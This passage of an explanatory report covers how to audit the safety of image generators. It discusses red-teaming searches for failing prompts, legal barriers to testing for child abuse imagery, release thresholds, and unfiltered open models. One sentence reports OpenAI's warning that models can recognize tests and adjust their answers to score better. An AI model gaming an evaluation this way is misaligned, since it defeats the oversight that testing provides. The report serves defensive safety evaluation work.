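For other harms, the gap is too large to explain this way. OpenAI's hostile prompts about hate led to an unsafe picture from Images 2.0 0.36% of the time, compared with 31.0% for the prompts in White Circle's search. Adaptive prompts would explain some of this difference, but the two judges probably also applied different standards for hate. White Circle's annotators agreed less about hate than about any other harm. The comparison supports Kharlapenko's complaint, reported by Infobae, that safety tests of image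 generators have no agreed minimum standards for measuring such weaknesses.

Denominators and judges can't easily explain why the trends point in opposite directions, provided each company treated both versions alike. A fixed list and a search can disagree about the trend because they test different prompts. In this invented example, a developer improves the safeguards against familiar wordings but accidentally weakens them elsewhere:

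| Wording of the hostile request | Old version fails | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, on the fixed list | 2% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar, found by a search | 3% | 8% |

The measured failure rate halves with the fixed list but more than doubles with the search. The new version is safer overall if fewer than one in six hostile requests use the unfamiliar wording, and more dangerous if more do. That share can rise quickly once somebody posts a successful prompt online.

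OpenAI's apparent improvement on sexual prompts could be due to chance, as could part of the increase in White Circle's search. The versions' safeguards may also have differed between OpenAI's tests and the public API.

According to Watson, White Circle has suggested two causes for the increase. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the developers may have put more effort into new abilities than into safeguards. White Circle hasn't proved either explanation. The first only partly fits Flare, because OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* describes its image quality as comparable to that of GPT Image 2. But a model can get better at following instructions without making better pictures.

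A developer could narrow down the cause by testing all four combinations of the old and new generators with the old and new checks. If the failure rate rises whenever the new generator is present, the generator is the problem, and if it rises only with the new checks, the problem is probably in the checks. Outsiders can't run this experiment on a hosted product because they can't swap its parts.

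OpenAI divides the work the same way for AI models in general, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. It uses fixed tests to compare generations of models and check repairs, and adaptive audits to find weaknesses those tests miss. It also warns that models can recognize a test and adjust their answers to score better.

To compare two versions, the auditor should therefore use both fixed prompts and a search for failures. Running the same fixed prompts on each version gives a paired comparison. The auditor can then search each version from scratch with the same budget, and try each version on the prompts that made the other fail. Testing the new version only on the old version's failures would favour the new one, because the search selected those prompts for making the old version fail.

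### T2ISafety scores and the move to Images 2.6

Public benchmarks let outsiders compare products from different developers on the same set of prompts. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives safe rates of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on the T2ISafety benchmark. Both models did badly on violence and disturbing content.

The older SDXL scored higher in the original tests by Li and colleagues, with 83% for toxicity and 67% for privacy, but this doesn't show that Nano Banana Pro is less safe. The newer figures cover whole commercial products, and a change in the judge or the prompts could also have affected the scores. An older generator may score better simply because it can't draw what a harmful prompt describes. Running SDXL again under the 2026 protocol would show how much of the difference comes from the test.

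The safe rate also does not show how the two newer products fail. XSafeAI found that Nano Banana Pro often altered a harmful prompt to produce a milder image. Seedream tended to either block a request or let it through, and the images from requests it let through were often highly toxic. Because a failure rate counts mild and extreme violations equally, an auditor comparing such products should also record severity, perhaps by reporting the share of images at each severity level.

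The rates for Images 2.5 do not apply to Images 2.6, which has its own OpenAI system card. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) reports that the new release again has a Flare and a Sunburst model, so an auditor can compare each with its predecessor on the same prompts.

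## How can a developer test for images that are illegal to create?

Auditors usually measure failures by generating images and counting those that break the rules. Generating sexual images of children can be a crime, even if the auditor only wanted to test a safeguard. Developers therefore have the least direct evidence about a harm that many people would consider the most important to prevent.

The problem is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for such images online, found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 that were illegal under British law, Watson reports. That was about 40% more than in all of 2025. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the IWF's count of AI-generated abuse videos in 2025 as 3,443. The percentage increase it reports implies a count of only 13 the year before.

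These counts depend partly on where the charity looked, and they don't show which generators made the images. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* attributes many such images to open-source models whose training data contained pictures of real abuse. It adds that models sold to the general public could also produce such images, perhaps by accident.

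### What British law forbids

British law applies even if a tester generates images of only invented children. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that the Protection of Children Act covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. Cartoon-style images may also be illegal, because a 2009 law bans some non-photographic images of children.

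One reason testing is difficult is that a test can produce an illegal image by accident, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). Companies that want to test for abuse images are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk", according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). They therefore cannot tell when a safeguard fails or whether a repair has worked.

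The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) extends the offence of possessing a guide to child abuse so that it also covers guidance on creating abuse images. An auditor's saved list of prompts that produce such images might count as guidance. The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a program made or adapted to create these images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The government says this offence is aimed at offenders who modify models and will not criminalize AI developers, but an auditor who studied a modified model would still have to possess it. Neither change had taken effect by August 2026.

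### The UK's plan for authorized testers

In November 2025, the UK government proposed a legal defence for authorized testers, whom ministers would choose. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as candidates. Parliament passed the proposal as section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which took effect on June 29, 2026.

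Section 111 protects testers only after ministers write regulations, get Parliament's approval, and then authorize each tester. Until then, a developer who generates such images as a test takes the same legal risk as before. It is unclear whether ministers have written any regulations yet.

An authorized tester could check whether someone has adapted a model to make prohibited images, or whether an ordinary model can make them. The defence can cover images of children, extreme pornography, and intimate images of adults made without their consent. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) adds that the defence extends to tests of whether a system gives advice on grooming children.

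The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, expects ministers to authorize only a small number of organizations to run these tests. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says the institute will help the Home Office design conditions that keep images from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect researchers' wellbeing. Ministers could charge fees, withdraw an authorization or make breaking the conditions a criminal offence punishable by a fine. The government wants to set the conditions outside the Act because the technology changes quickly and new testers may need approval at short notice.

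The defence would apply only to British offences. A company that ran its tests on servers in another country would also have to comply with that country's law.

### Proposals in the United States

American law treats images of invented children differently from British law. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show minors. The next year, Congress passed narrower bans on obscene images of minors and on computer-generated images that viewers could not distinguish from those of a real child. Federal law also covers pictures altered to show an identifiable child. The two countries' laws still differ, and in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) discusses an American decision that he thinks would fail in Britain.

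These distinctions give a tester little protection, because nobody knows how realistic an image will look or whether it will resemble an actual child before generating it.

Tech Policy Press reports that Stanford researchers have recommended that Congress create a safe harbor, a rule that would let companies test their models for abuse images without fear of prosecution. A safe harbor could protect any company that met written conditions, whereas the British plan requires a minister to approve each tester. The American approach would make testing easier for small developers but give the government less chance to inspect a tester's security in advance.

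The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* describes a bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim to remove abuse images from training data. Cleaning the data is a separate task from testing the finished model, so legal protection for one would not automatically cover the other.

### Four indirect tests

Most companies have had to rely on indirect methods, which AISI calls imperfect. Each covers a different part of the system:

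| Method | What it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data | Abuse images that the model would learn from | Whether the model can combine things it learned from harmless pictures |
| Test the separate abilities | Whether the model can draw children, and whether it can draw nude adults | Whether it will combine the two |
| Send prompts with the generator disconnected | Whether the prompt check blocks the request | The generator and the image check |
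| Have an authorized body test the image check | The share of its abuse images that the check catches | Whether the generator produces such images |

A developer can search training data for known abuse images with hash matching, which compares each picture's digital fingerprint with those of images that investigators have identified. Detecting new abuse images requires a classifier. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* describes using both tools, including a classifier from the child-safety organization Thorn that checks what users upload. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) recommends using similar tools to remove abuse images from training data.

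The size of the training data makes it difficult to screen for abuse images. Suppose a billion pictures include 100 abuse images, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one harmless picture in 10,000. It misses 10 abuse images and flags about 100,000 harmless pictures that someone has to review. Even a model trained on clean data could still generate abuse images, because image generators can combine subjects that never appeared together in training.

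An auditor can test for the risk of sexual images of children without requesting any, by checking separately whether the model can draw children and whether it can draw nudity. One set of prompts asks for children in everyday scenes, and the other asks for nudity only in people who are clearly adults. A model that cannot draw nudity is less likely to produce sexual images of children. If it can draw both, the danger is real, but the test does not show how well the safeguards contain it. The developer can then assume the worst, as OpenAI did when it treated Images 2.0 as highly capable in biology, or remove explicit pictures from the training data. The adult prompts still carry some risk because the model may draw someone who looks under 18, so the auditor should get legal advice beforehand on how to stop the test and whom to notify.

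Testing refusals is safer than generating images. An auditor can disconnect the generator, send forbidden requests to the prompt check and record which ones it lets through. The test should also include acceptable requests, such as a family at the beach or a diagram for a pediatrician, to measure over-refusal.

A refusal test can't show how many of the prompt check's misses the image check would catch. In OpenAI's April test on other harms, the image check caught most of them. A refusal test also reveals little about prompts that sound innocent, which a prompt check has no obvious reason to block.

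Outsiders can't safely run this test on a public product. When OpenAI flags an attempt to get abuse images from ChatGPT, it deletes the conversation and suspends the user for 24 hours, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. Repeated attempts can lead to a report to the police. An outside auditor would need the developer to provide a separate test system and agree on the prompts in advance.

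The developer can test the image check by sending it to an organization that is legally allowed to hold abuse images. That organization runs the check on its collection and returns only the counts, which the developer can use to calculate recall. The organization should also run the check on harmless pictures of children to measure false alarms. However, the check may do worse on images from a new generator than on the older ones in the collection. A safety protocol from AISI and Thorn lists reliable detection of abuse images in models' outputs as an unsolved problem.

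If a model's weights are open, someone can also change the model after the audit. According to the UK government, offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. AISI accepts that checks on the original model before release cannot fully prevent this.

### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for visual signs of abuse, so it can flag images that hash matching would miss. It gives each image a risk score to help reviewers prioritize, and a separate signal for whether AI may have made the image. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main US reporting system for online child exploitation, helped develop it.

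OpenAI estimates that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abuse images. In a test on images from OpenAI's products, human reviewers confirmed 72% of its flags as previously unknown abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. If both figures applied to the same images, 1,000 flags from the existing tool would compare with the new classifier's flags like this:

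| | Existing tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
| Abuse images | about 374 | about 374 |
| Harmless images | about 626 | about 146 |
| Precision | 37% | 72% |

This fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* gives a different account, in which the 48% reduction applies only to false flags. With a final precision of 72%, the existing tool's precision would already have been 57% and could not have doubled, so the first account is probably right.

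The comparison does not measure the classifier's recall, because two tools that find the same number of abuse images may both miss half of them. A developer also cannot assume 72% precision when searching training data, where abuse images are probably much rarer than among the pictures OpenAI tested. The classifier may also perform worse for some children than it does on average, so a developer should check its model card for separate results by age, sex and skin tone.

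Mistakes in the AI signal could be serious because police need to know which images show real children in danger, and a real photograph mislabelled as AI-generated might get less urgent attention. OpenAI says people must review the results. It offers the classifier free to vetted organizations, but not to individual developers without training in reviewing such material, according to UA.News. The restriction is sensible, but it may leave the smallest developers of open-weight models without the tool.

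### Intimate images of real adults

Auditors can test directly for intimate images of adults who consent. In Britain, the offence is creating an intimate image of someone who has not agreed to it, so an auditor can test whether an image editor will undress adult volunteers in their own photographs.

British developers have a legal reason to run such tests. Since June 29, 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a crime, with a maximum sentence of three years, to make or supply a tool for use in creating fake intimate images. A tool meets this description if a reasonable person would consider it to be for that use. A developer has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making such images without consent, and records of thorough testing would presumably help to prove that. The authorized-tester defence cannot cover this offence.

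Volunteers' written consent should cover the kinds of edits, who will see the results and when the auditor will delete them. Volunteers should be able to withdraw at any time. It is better not to recruit the developer's employees, who may find it hard to refuse. The auditor should also keep the images away from outside services, including commercial models used as judges, because a leak can't be undone, even if the volunteers consented to the edits.

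Few people are likely to volunteer, and results from the same person's photographs are correlated. Suppose 20 volunteers each provide photographs for 50 edits, and the correlation between results for the same person is 0.1. By the formula used earlier for repeated votes, the 1,000 edits are equivalent to about 169 independent ones. If the auditor saw no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent edits. Recruiting more people would be more informative than making more edits of each person.

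Volunteers also can't stand in for celebrities, because a system may have special protections for famous people and the generator may be able to draw them without a photograph. An auditor can disconnect the generator and test whether the system refuses requests that name celebrities, but this doesn't test the image check.

Faces generated by AI for the test are easier to obtain in large numbers and in a balanced range of ages and skin tones. However, a synthetic face may happen to resemble a real person, and one that looks under 18 could turn a lawful test into a crime. The auditor should therefore use faces of clearly older adults, although this leaves out young adults, who may be common targets of real abuse.

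A system might also treat a synthetic face differently from a photograph of a real person, for example if it detects an AI watermark in the upload. The auditor can check this by requesting the same harmless edit, such as adding a hat, for synthetic faces and volunteers' photographs. If the refusal rates differ, the results for synthetic faces may not apply to real people. Equal rates are reassuring, but the system might still treat the two kinds of face differently when the request is sexual.

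### Should more people be allowed to test directly?

The case for a wider exemption is that only a direct test can show whether the whole system works. A developer may have clean training data and a good prompt check and still release a generator that makes abuse images from requests nobody thought to block. If ministers authorize only a few organizations, small developers and independent researchers will still have to rely on indirect tests, while offenders will test the model without permission after its release. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the British plan but said that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

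Opponents can point out that every successful test creates an abuse image, which may resemble a real child and could leak. A broad exemption might also let offenders caught with such images claim they were testing a model. Reviewing the images may harm the reviewers. A developer also may not need to prove that a model fails before building safeguards, because it can assume that a model able to draw children and nudity can combine them.

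That last argument is a good reason to add safeguards before any direct test, but it doesn't help a developer find out whether those safeguards work. Testers can limit the number of illegal images by generating one at a time and stopping at the first failure. If 300 attempts produce no failure, the failure rate for those prompts is probably below 1%. If the 40th attempt fails, the tester has created one illegal image and knows that the system needs repair. One failure is too little to estimate the failure rate precisely, but a precise figure is hardly worth creating more abuse images.

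Testers can stop at the first illegal image only if the judge recognizes it, so an authorized body would first need to measure the judge's recall. Testers would also need a secure system that deletes the images once the law no longer requires keeping them. Few small developers could provide all this themselves. A narrow exemption could still help them if an authorized charity or government laboratory tested their models and let independent researchers propose the tests.

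## How do the checks fit into a release process?

The order in which a developer runs these tests affects how useful the results are. Results from a bias test on a half-trained model may not apply to the model that users get, and a developer who sets the limit on failures after seeing the results can choose one that the model already meets.

### From a list of harms to a public release

The table sets out a workable order. At a small company one person may fill several of these roles, but whoever gives the verdict should not also be responsible for launching on time.

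| Step | Evidence produced | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the scope | Harms to test, violation criteria, limits on failures | Head of safety, with the executive who will approve the release |
| 2. Test early checkpoints | Kinds of failure in the bare model | Model developers choose what to retrain |
| 3. Freeze the release candidate | Exact versions of the model, safeguards and settings | Release manager |
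| 4. Run the fixed test set, bias tests and search | Failure rates, distributions of people, failing prompts | Lead auditor decides when testing is complete |
| 5. Give a verdict | Each result beside its limit | The executive, on the auditor's advice |
| 6. Repair and retest | List of changes, new results | Developers choose the repair, and the lead auditor decides whether it worked |
| 7. Release to a few users | Real requests, complaints, a sample of pictures | The executive decides whether to expand |
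| 8. Monitor after release | Reports from users, failure rates in samples | Head of safety, who can switch off a feature |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Testing one early is useful because some repairs, such as removing a kind of picture from the training data, are easy only while training is under way. *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026), by the red-teaming firm Alice, describes such tests for Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models. Alice found that checkpoints from before safety training could produce sexually explicit images and deepfakes, including intimate images of people who had not consented. Black Forest Labs used the findings in retraining. Early results can't settle whether to release the model, because it changes afterwards.

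The developer has to stop changing the product before running the tests that will inform the release decision. If engineers adjust a filter after the fixed test and again after the bias tests, each result applies to a different version of the system, and none applies to the version that goes on sale. The developer should record the model file, every filter and its settings, and any instructions that rewrite the user's prompt in the version being tested.

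Some published documents make it hard to tell which version the developer tested. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026), for example, gives the release date as June 2 and the training dates as "April 17, 2026 – Ongoing". Microsoft may have tested and released one saved copy while it kept training another. If so, the card should identify the copy it tested and released, since a later one could behave differently under the same name. OpenAI, by contrast, attributed its April results for the thinking mode to the final checkpoint.

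### Setting limits before the results arrive

A useful limit specifies the prompts, the judge, the number of images and the denominator of the failure rate. "No more than 1% unsafe" could mean 1% of prompts or 1% of delivered images. If a system refuses 90% of hostile prompts and half of the images it delivers are unsafe, it fails on 5% of prompts but on 50% of delivered images. Alice tested 14 image generators with 1,510 adversarial prompts in November 2026 and reported that high refusal rates hid unsafe images.

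Developers often compare a new version with the last one instead of setting an absolute limit, as OpenAI did for Images 2.5. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) reports safety results "broadly consistent with the prior model version". This comparison catches a sudden decline but can miss a slow one. If each of five releases had a failure rate 20% higher than the one before, too small a change for most tests to detect, the rate would end up about two and a half times its starting level. Comparing each version with a fixed limit as well prevents this drift.

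Some harms call for zero tolerance, meaning that one confirmed failure stops the release. A model can pass under this rule and still have a true failure rate above zero. The rule also needs a minimum number of images, since a developer could otherwise pass by generating only ten.

The limits should also cover over-refusal. An executive may have a good reason to release a product that misses a limit, such as discovering that the judge was wrong. The executive should then record and sign the reason, so that the exception doesn't quietly become the new limit.

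### What to do with the prompts that failed

A search gives the auditor a list of failing prompts. If the developers get the whole list, they may fix only those wordings, and the system may still fail on slightly different ones, as ChatGPT did after OpenAI blocked Mindgard's prompt.

The auditor should first group the failures by cause. In the picture-book example, the birthday cakes would form one group and the bedside candles another. Within each group, the auditor gives most of the prompts to the developers and holds back some with clearly different wording. If the prompts were split at random, a held-back prompt might differ by only one word from a prompt the developers were given, so it would be a poor test of whether the repair generalizes.

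Suppose a search finds 90 failing prompts. The auditor gives 60 to the developers, holds back 30, and runs all 90 again on both versions with new random seeds. The numbers are invented:

| Prompts | Old version fails again | Repaired version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the developers | 48 of 60 (80%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Held back | 24 of 30 (80%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |

The held-back prompts still fail 60% of the time, so the repair has mostly taught the system to recognize particular wordings. If the developers had retested only the 60 repaired prompts, they would have appeared to fix 95% of the problem.

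The auditor also needs the old version's results. The search selected these prompts because they had failed, but some failed only because of an unlucky seed, and a fifth pass the second time without any repair. Without the middle column, the auditor would credit the repair with a fall in the failure rate from 100% to 60% on the held-back prompts, which is twice the actual fall of 20 percentage points.

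After the retest, the prompts that exposed the repaired faults go into the regression tests, which the developers run on every later version to check that old faults have not come back. Once the developers have seen the held-back prompts, those belong in the regression tests too, and the auditor needs new ones for the next round.

For each failure, the auditor should also write a similar request that the system ought to accept. If the failure was an image of a severed hand, the acceptable request might be for a plaster cast of a hand in an art class. A crude filter would block both requests. The auditor should then search the repaired version for failures from scratch.

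### One release decision, with invented numbers

Suppose a company is preparing a photo editor. Before testing, it sets three limits. Unsafe pictures may reach the user on at most 2% of hostile prompts, and the system may block at most 7% of acceptable requests. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval must meet each of these two limits, so a small test with a lucky result is not enough. The third limit is zero intimate edits of real people, tested on photographs of consenting adult volunteers.

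| Test | Limit | First candidate | Second: stricter filter | Third: retrained editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures shown, hostile prompts | 2% | 36 of 3,000 (upper end 1.7%) | 21 of 3,000 (1.1%) | 33 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Acceptable requests blocked | 7% | 41 of 1,000 (5.5%) | 112 of 1,000 (13.3%) | 46 of 1,000 (6.1%) |
| Intimate edits of volunteers | None | 2 of 600 | 0 of 1,500 | 0 of 1,500 |

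The first candidate meets both percentage limits, but the two intimate edits stop the release. They are only 0.3% of attempts, so an average over all the tests would have hidden them.

The developers' quickest repair is a stricter filter. It stops the intimate edits and performs best on hostile prompts, but it also blocks more than one acceptable request in ten, perhaps including swimwear advertisements and advice on breastfeeding. That exceeds the company's limit on over-refusal, so the company can't release this version, even though an executive who wanted to launch that week might call it the safest. The company set the limit before anyone had a repair to defend.

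The third candidate, whose editor was retrained to leave clothing in place, meets all three limits. It can go to a limited release if it also passes the bias tests, the held-back prompts and a new search.

The auditor made 1,500 edits in the retest because 600 would have been too few. If the repair had done nothing and one edit in 300 still failed, a test of 600 edits would find no failures 13% of the time. With 1,500 edits, that chance falls below 1%. The calculation assumes the edits are independent, so the auditor needs many different volunteers.

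Retesting makes small tests even less reliable. If the developers tried five useless repairs and tested each with 600 edits, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 52%. The auditor should therefore report every repair tested, including those that failed.

### From a few users to everyone

A limited release tests the product on requests that the auditors did not write. Microsoft began offering MAI-Image-2.6 to developers in a private preview and planned to expand it to a public preview, although anyone could use the model on the company's demonstration site.

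Releasing a model to even a small share of a large service's traffic produces many images. At 3 billion images a week, a release to 0.1% of traffic would produce 3 million. If one image in a million were a serious failure, there would be a 95% chance of at least one in the first week. Someone still has to notice it, and the filter that missed it is a poor tool for finding it later. Within the privacy rules the service has promised its users, human reviewers can check a random sample, and a slower, more capable model can recheck images that the live filter passed.

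Failures in a limited release affect real people, so a developer should not use one to find out whether an image editor will undress strangers in photos. A limited release is better suited to learning which acceptable requests the filters block and how people use a new feature. Before it starts, the developer should decide what would end it, such as one confirmed intimate image of a real person, and make sure staff can switch off photo editing without taking down the whole service.

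### Which changes call for a new audit?

A product keeps changing after release, and a full audit of every change would be too slow. The tests to repeat depend on what changed:

| Change | Why the old results may no longer hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model, including a faster version | It may draw different things from the same prompts | Everything |
| New filter or filter setting | It may miss more violations or block more acceptable requests | Hostile and acceptable prompts, then a new search |
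| New language | Filters may understand it less well than the generator does | Harmful and harmless prompts from native speakers, bias tests |
| New interface, such as an API | It may bypass some of the safeguards | A sample of every test through the new route, and everything if the results differ |
| Photo editing | People who never used the service can become victims | New list of harms, then tests with photographs and whole conversations |

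If only the image check has changed, the auditor can run it on the saved images from the last audit instead of generating new ones. Comparing the old and new checks on the same images also shows which ones the new check misses. But the saved set has to include the images that the old safeguards blocked, or the auditor will not notice if the new check lets them through.

Companies differ in how they evaluate faster versions of a model. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2e Model Card* describes a model based on MAI-Image-2 that is four times as efficient, but for safety testing it only refers readers to the MAI-Image-2 card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image*, the card for another small model, has its own evaluation section. OpenAI tested the fast and precise versions of Images 2.5 separately.

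OpenAI's approach is safer because changes that make a model faster can also change the images it generates. Microsoft may well have tested MAI-Image-2e without describing the tests, but readers have no evidence that the parent model's results apply to it.

### Delay and withdrawal

Some companies release new image models every few months or more often. OpenAI released Images 2.6 less than two months after Images 2.5, so a two-month audit would not have fit between the two releases. To save time, the developer can write the criteria, recruit volunteers and calibrate the judge while the model is still in training. That leaves mainly the tests, the repairs and the human checks for the weeks before launch.

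A withdrawn feature can be unavailable for much longer than testing would have taken. After Gemini produced inaccurate historical pictures in February 2024, Google stopped the app from generating images of people for about six months. If a feature earns $1 million a week, a two-week delay for testing costs $2 million and a six-month withdrawal costs $26 million. The delay therefore pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a withdrawal by more than about 8 percentage points.

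That calculation leaves out the harm to the people in the pictures, which continues after the company switches the feature off. It also leaves out users who go without the product during the two weeks, though for most of them this is a minor inconvenience. A developer that counts only its own costs will therefore do too little testing for severe harms.

A developer can often delay only the dangerous part of a release. The company in the example could have launched with editing disabled for photographs of people while it retrained the editor. It would have kept most of the income and tested the rest of the product on real requests.

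### What four companies publish about their releases

OpenAI publishes the most detailed results of the four, but for categories such as violence or hate, it specifies no failure rate that would stop a release. It also runs several extra evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors", but the Images 2.5 card doesn't include their results.

Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) describes the company's red-teaming process more clearly than the results. According to the card, the red team attacked the model in eight categories of harm, imitating both unskilled users and expert attackers. It reported the weaknesses to the developers, who fixed them, and then attacked the new version. After several rounds, the number of findings "decreased significantly", and most of those left took moderate to high effort to reproduce.

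This is a sensible cycle, but Microsoft gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell whether the findings fell from 500 to 50 or from 50 to 20. Some decline would also be expected because red-teamers usually find the easy failures first. Microsoft also released the model with known weaknesses. That may have been reasonable for mild gore and much less so for intimate images, but Microsoft doesn't say which harms remained.

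Microsoft gave even less detail as its products became more capable. MAI-Image-2 accepted only text, while version 2.6 can edit photographs, which exposes a new group of people to harm. In the card for 2.6, Microsoft reports tests on "adversarial safety scenarios" but does not describe a separate test of photo editing.

Google DeepMind's model card for a February 2026 model, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, describes evaluations and red-teaming that helped improve the model and inform decisions. Google tests both its models and the products built on them, according to its *AI Responsibility Update 2026*. Its public list, *Model cards*, has separate cards for its recent image models and shows when each card was last updated, which helps outsiders match a test to the right version.

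Much of what is public about Black Forest Labs' testing comes from Alice, which sells red-teaming and has an interest in making the work look successful. Alice describes rounds of attacks before major launches, using hundreds of prompts written by specialists. The two companies jointly set the acceptable level of risk, but Alice does not give the thresholds. A few hundred prompts can reveal serious weaknesses but are too few to show that failures are rare.

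Companies have a good reason to keep their test prompts private, since attackers could use the prompts that cause failures, but that reason doesn't apply to release thresholds. Publishing a threshold would mainly let outsiders see when a company had missed it, which may be why companies hesitate, but it would also make the published failure rates much more meaningful.

### When anyone can download the model

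Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the model or stop people from removing the filters, so its release limits should apply to the model without filters. In OpenAI's April test, the filters cut the failure rate of Images 2.0 in standard mode from 22% to 0.9%. Anyone who ran a similar open model without filters would get the higher failure rate.

An auditor should also test how easily others could restore an ability that the developer removed. For example, the auditor can train a copy of the model on lawful pictures of consenting adults and record how much training it takes before the model draws nudity again. If a few hours on one computer are enough, the developer should treat the model as if it still had the ability.

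People already modify open models on a large scale. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found thousands of downloadable model versions made for deepfakes on Civitai and Hugging Face, two of the largest sites for sharing models. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han (2026) systematically tested open text-to-image models and found that some that seemed harmless produced unsafe images. Some download pages don't mention these risks, so their descriptions can't replace an audit.

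Hosting sites can limit the spread because a few of them distribute much of the material. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a small number of models produce a disproportionate share of the sexual AI videos online, and a few sites distribute most of the variants of one of these model families, Wan 2.x.

When one site bans models, users often move them to another. After Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Removing a file also leaves its uploader free to post another. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that Hugging Face had removed some or all of the content from users identified in an earlier investigation, but most of those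 users still appeared to have accounts.

### Seven of nine photo editors

Hugging Face also runs small web apps, called Spaces, that let people use a model in a browser. The site had about 1.5 million of them in July 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), published that month, reports an investigation by the nonprofit AI Forensics into how easily these apps could produce intimate images of people without their consent.

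Researchers identified the nine models behind the image-editing apps that Hugging Face ranked highest. They gave each model the same AI-generated photograph of a clothed person and one undisguised request to undress her. Seven of the nine complied.

A single request can't show how often the models would comply, and the two that did not might have complied with another seed or wording. A more elaborate test was hardly necessary for the other seven, since a direct request is the first thing an abuser would try.

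The researchers then looked for safeguards in the apps. They collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and used a language model to review the source code of the nearly 500 that made images or video. Only 3% showed signs of checking the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The few that did check usually relied on the filter that comes with Stable Diffusion. This suggests that a developer of an open model can do some good by including a filter that is on by default, even though anyone can remove it, because few app makers add their own. The review could have missed filters that ran elsewhere, such as on another company's server.

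The 1,081 requests mentioned earlier, 73% of them sexual, were in 33 languages and came from editing Spaces that AI Forensics set up itself. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognizable person, so safeguards that protect celebrities would have helped very few of the people pictured, though some of those people may have been AI-generated.

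The 73% figure may not be a minimum, although Bouchaud and Semenzin consider it one because they did not advertise the apps for sexual use. People who got no picture may have reworded their request and tried again, and the researchers recorded no identities, so a few persistent users could account for many of the requests. The researchers also used a language model to classify the requests and checked only some of its answers by hand.

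Hugging Face told the news agency AFP that it took the findings seriously and would act where they revealed gaps, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026). But it rejected the claim that moderation was systematically absent, and said the methods produced many false positives and distorted the overall picture. This objection applies more strongly to the code review and the classified requests, which both relied on a language model, than to the test of the nine models, whose output the researchers examined themselves.

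Senator Maggie Hassan then asked Hugging Face, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), whether it had tried to filter prompts or scan outputs across its whole platform. Citing WIRED, she noted that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in some app developers' use of safeguards but had said that doing so was not technically possible.

A host may be able to test apps automatically instead of inspecting every prompt. On August 5, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce intimate images, and reported finding such apps on Hugging Face. The site could run a similar test before it promotes an app and whenever the app's code or model changes, starting with the most popular apps. A person should confirm each positive result before the site removes anything, which would address the false positives that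 Hugging Face complained about.

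## Who requires these audits, and who should carry them out?

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), to show the women in bikinis, in transparent clothes or in sexual poses. Grok posted the edited pictures publicly. The women had not consented, and some of the people in the photographs were children. Similar cases had surfaced in May 2025, but the practice became a trend in December.

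### How many pictures Grok made

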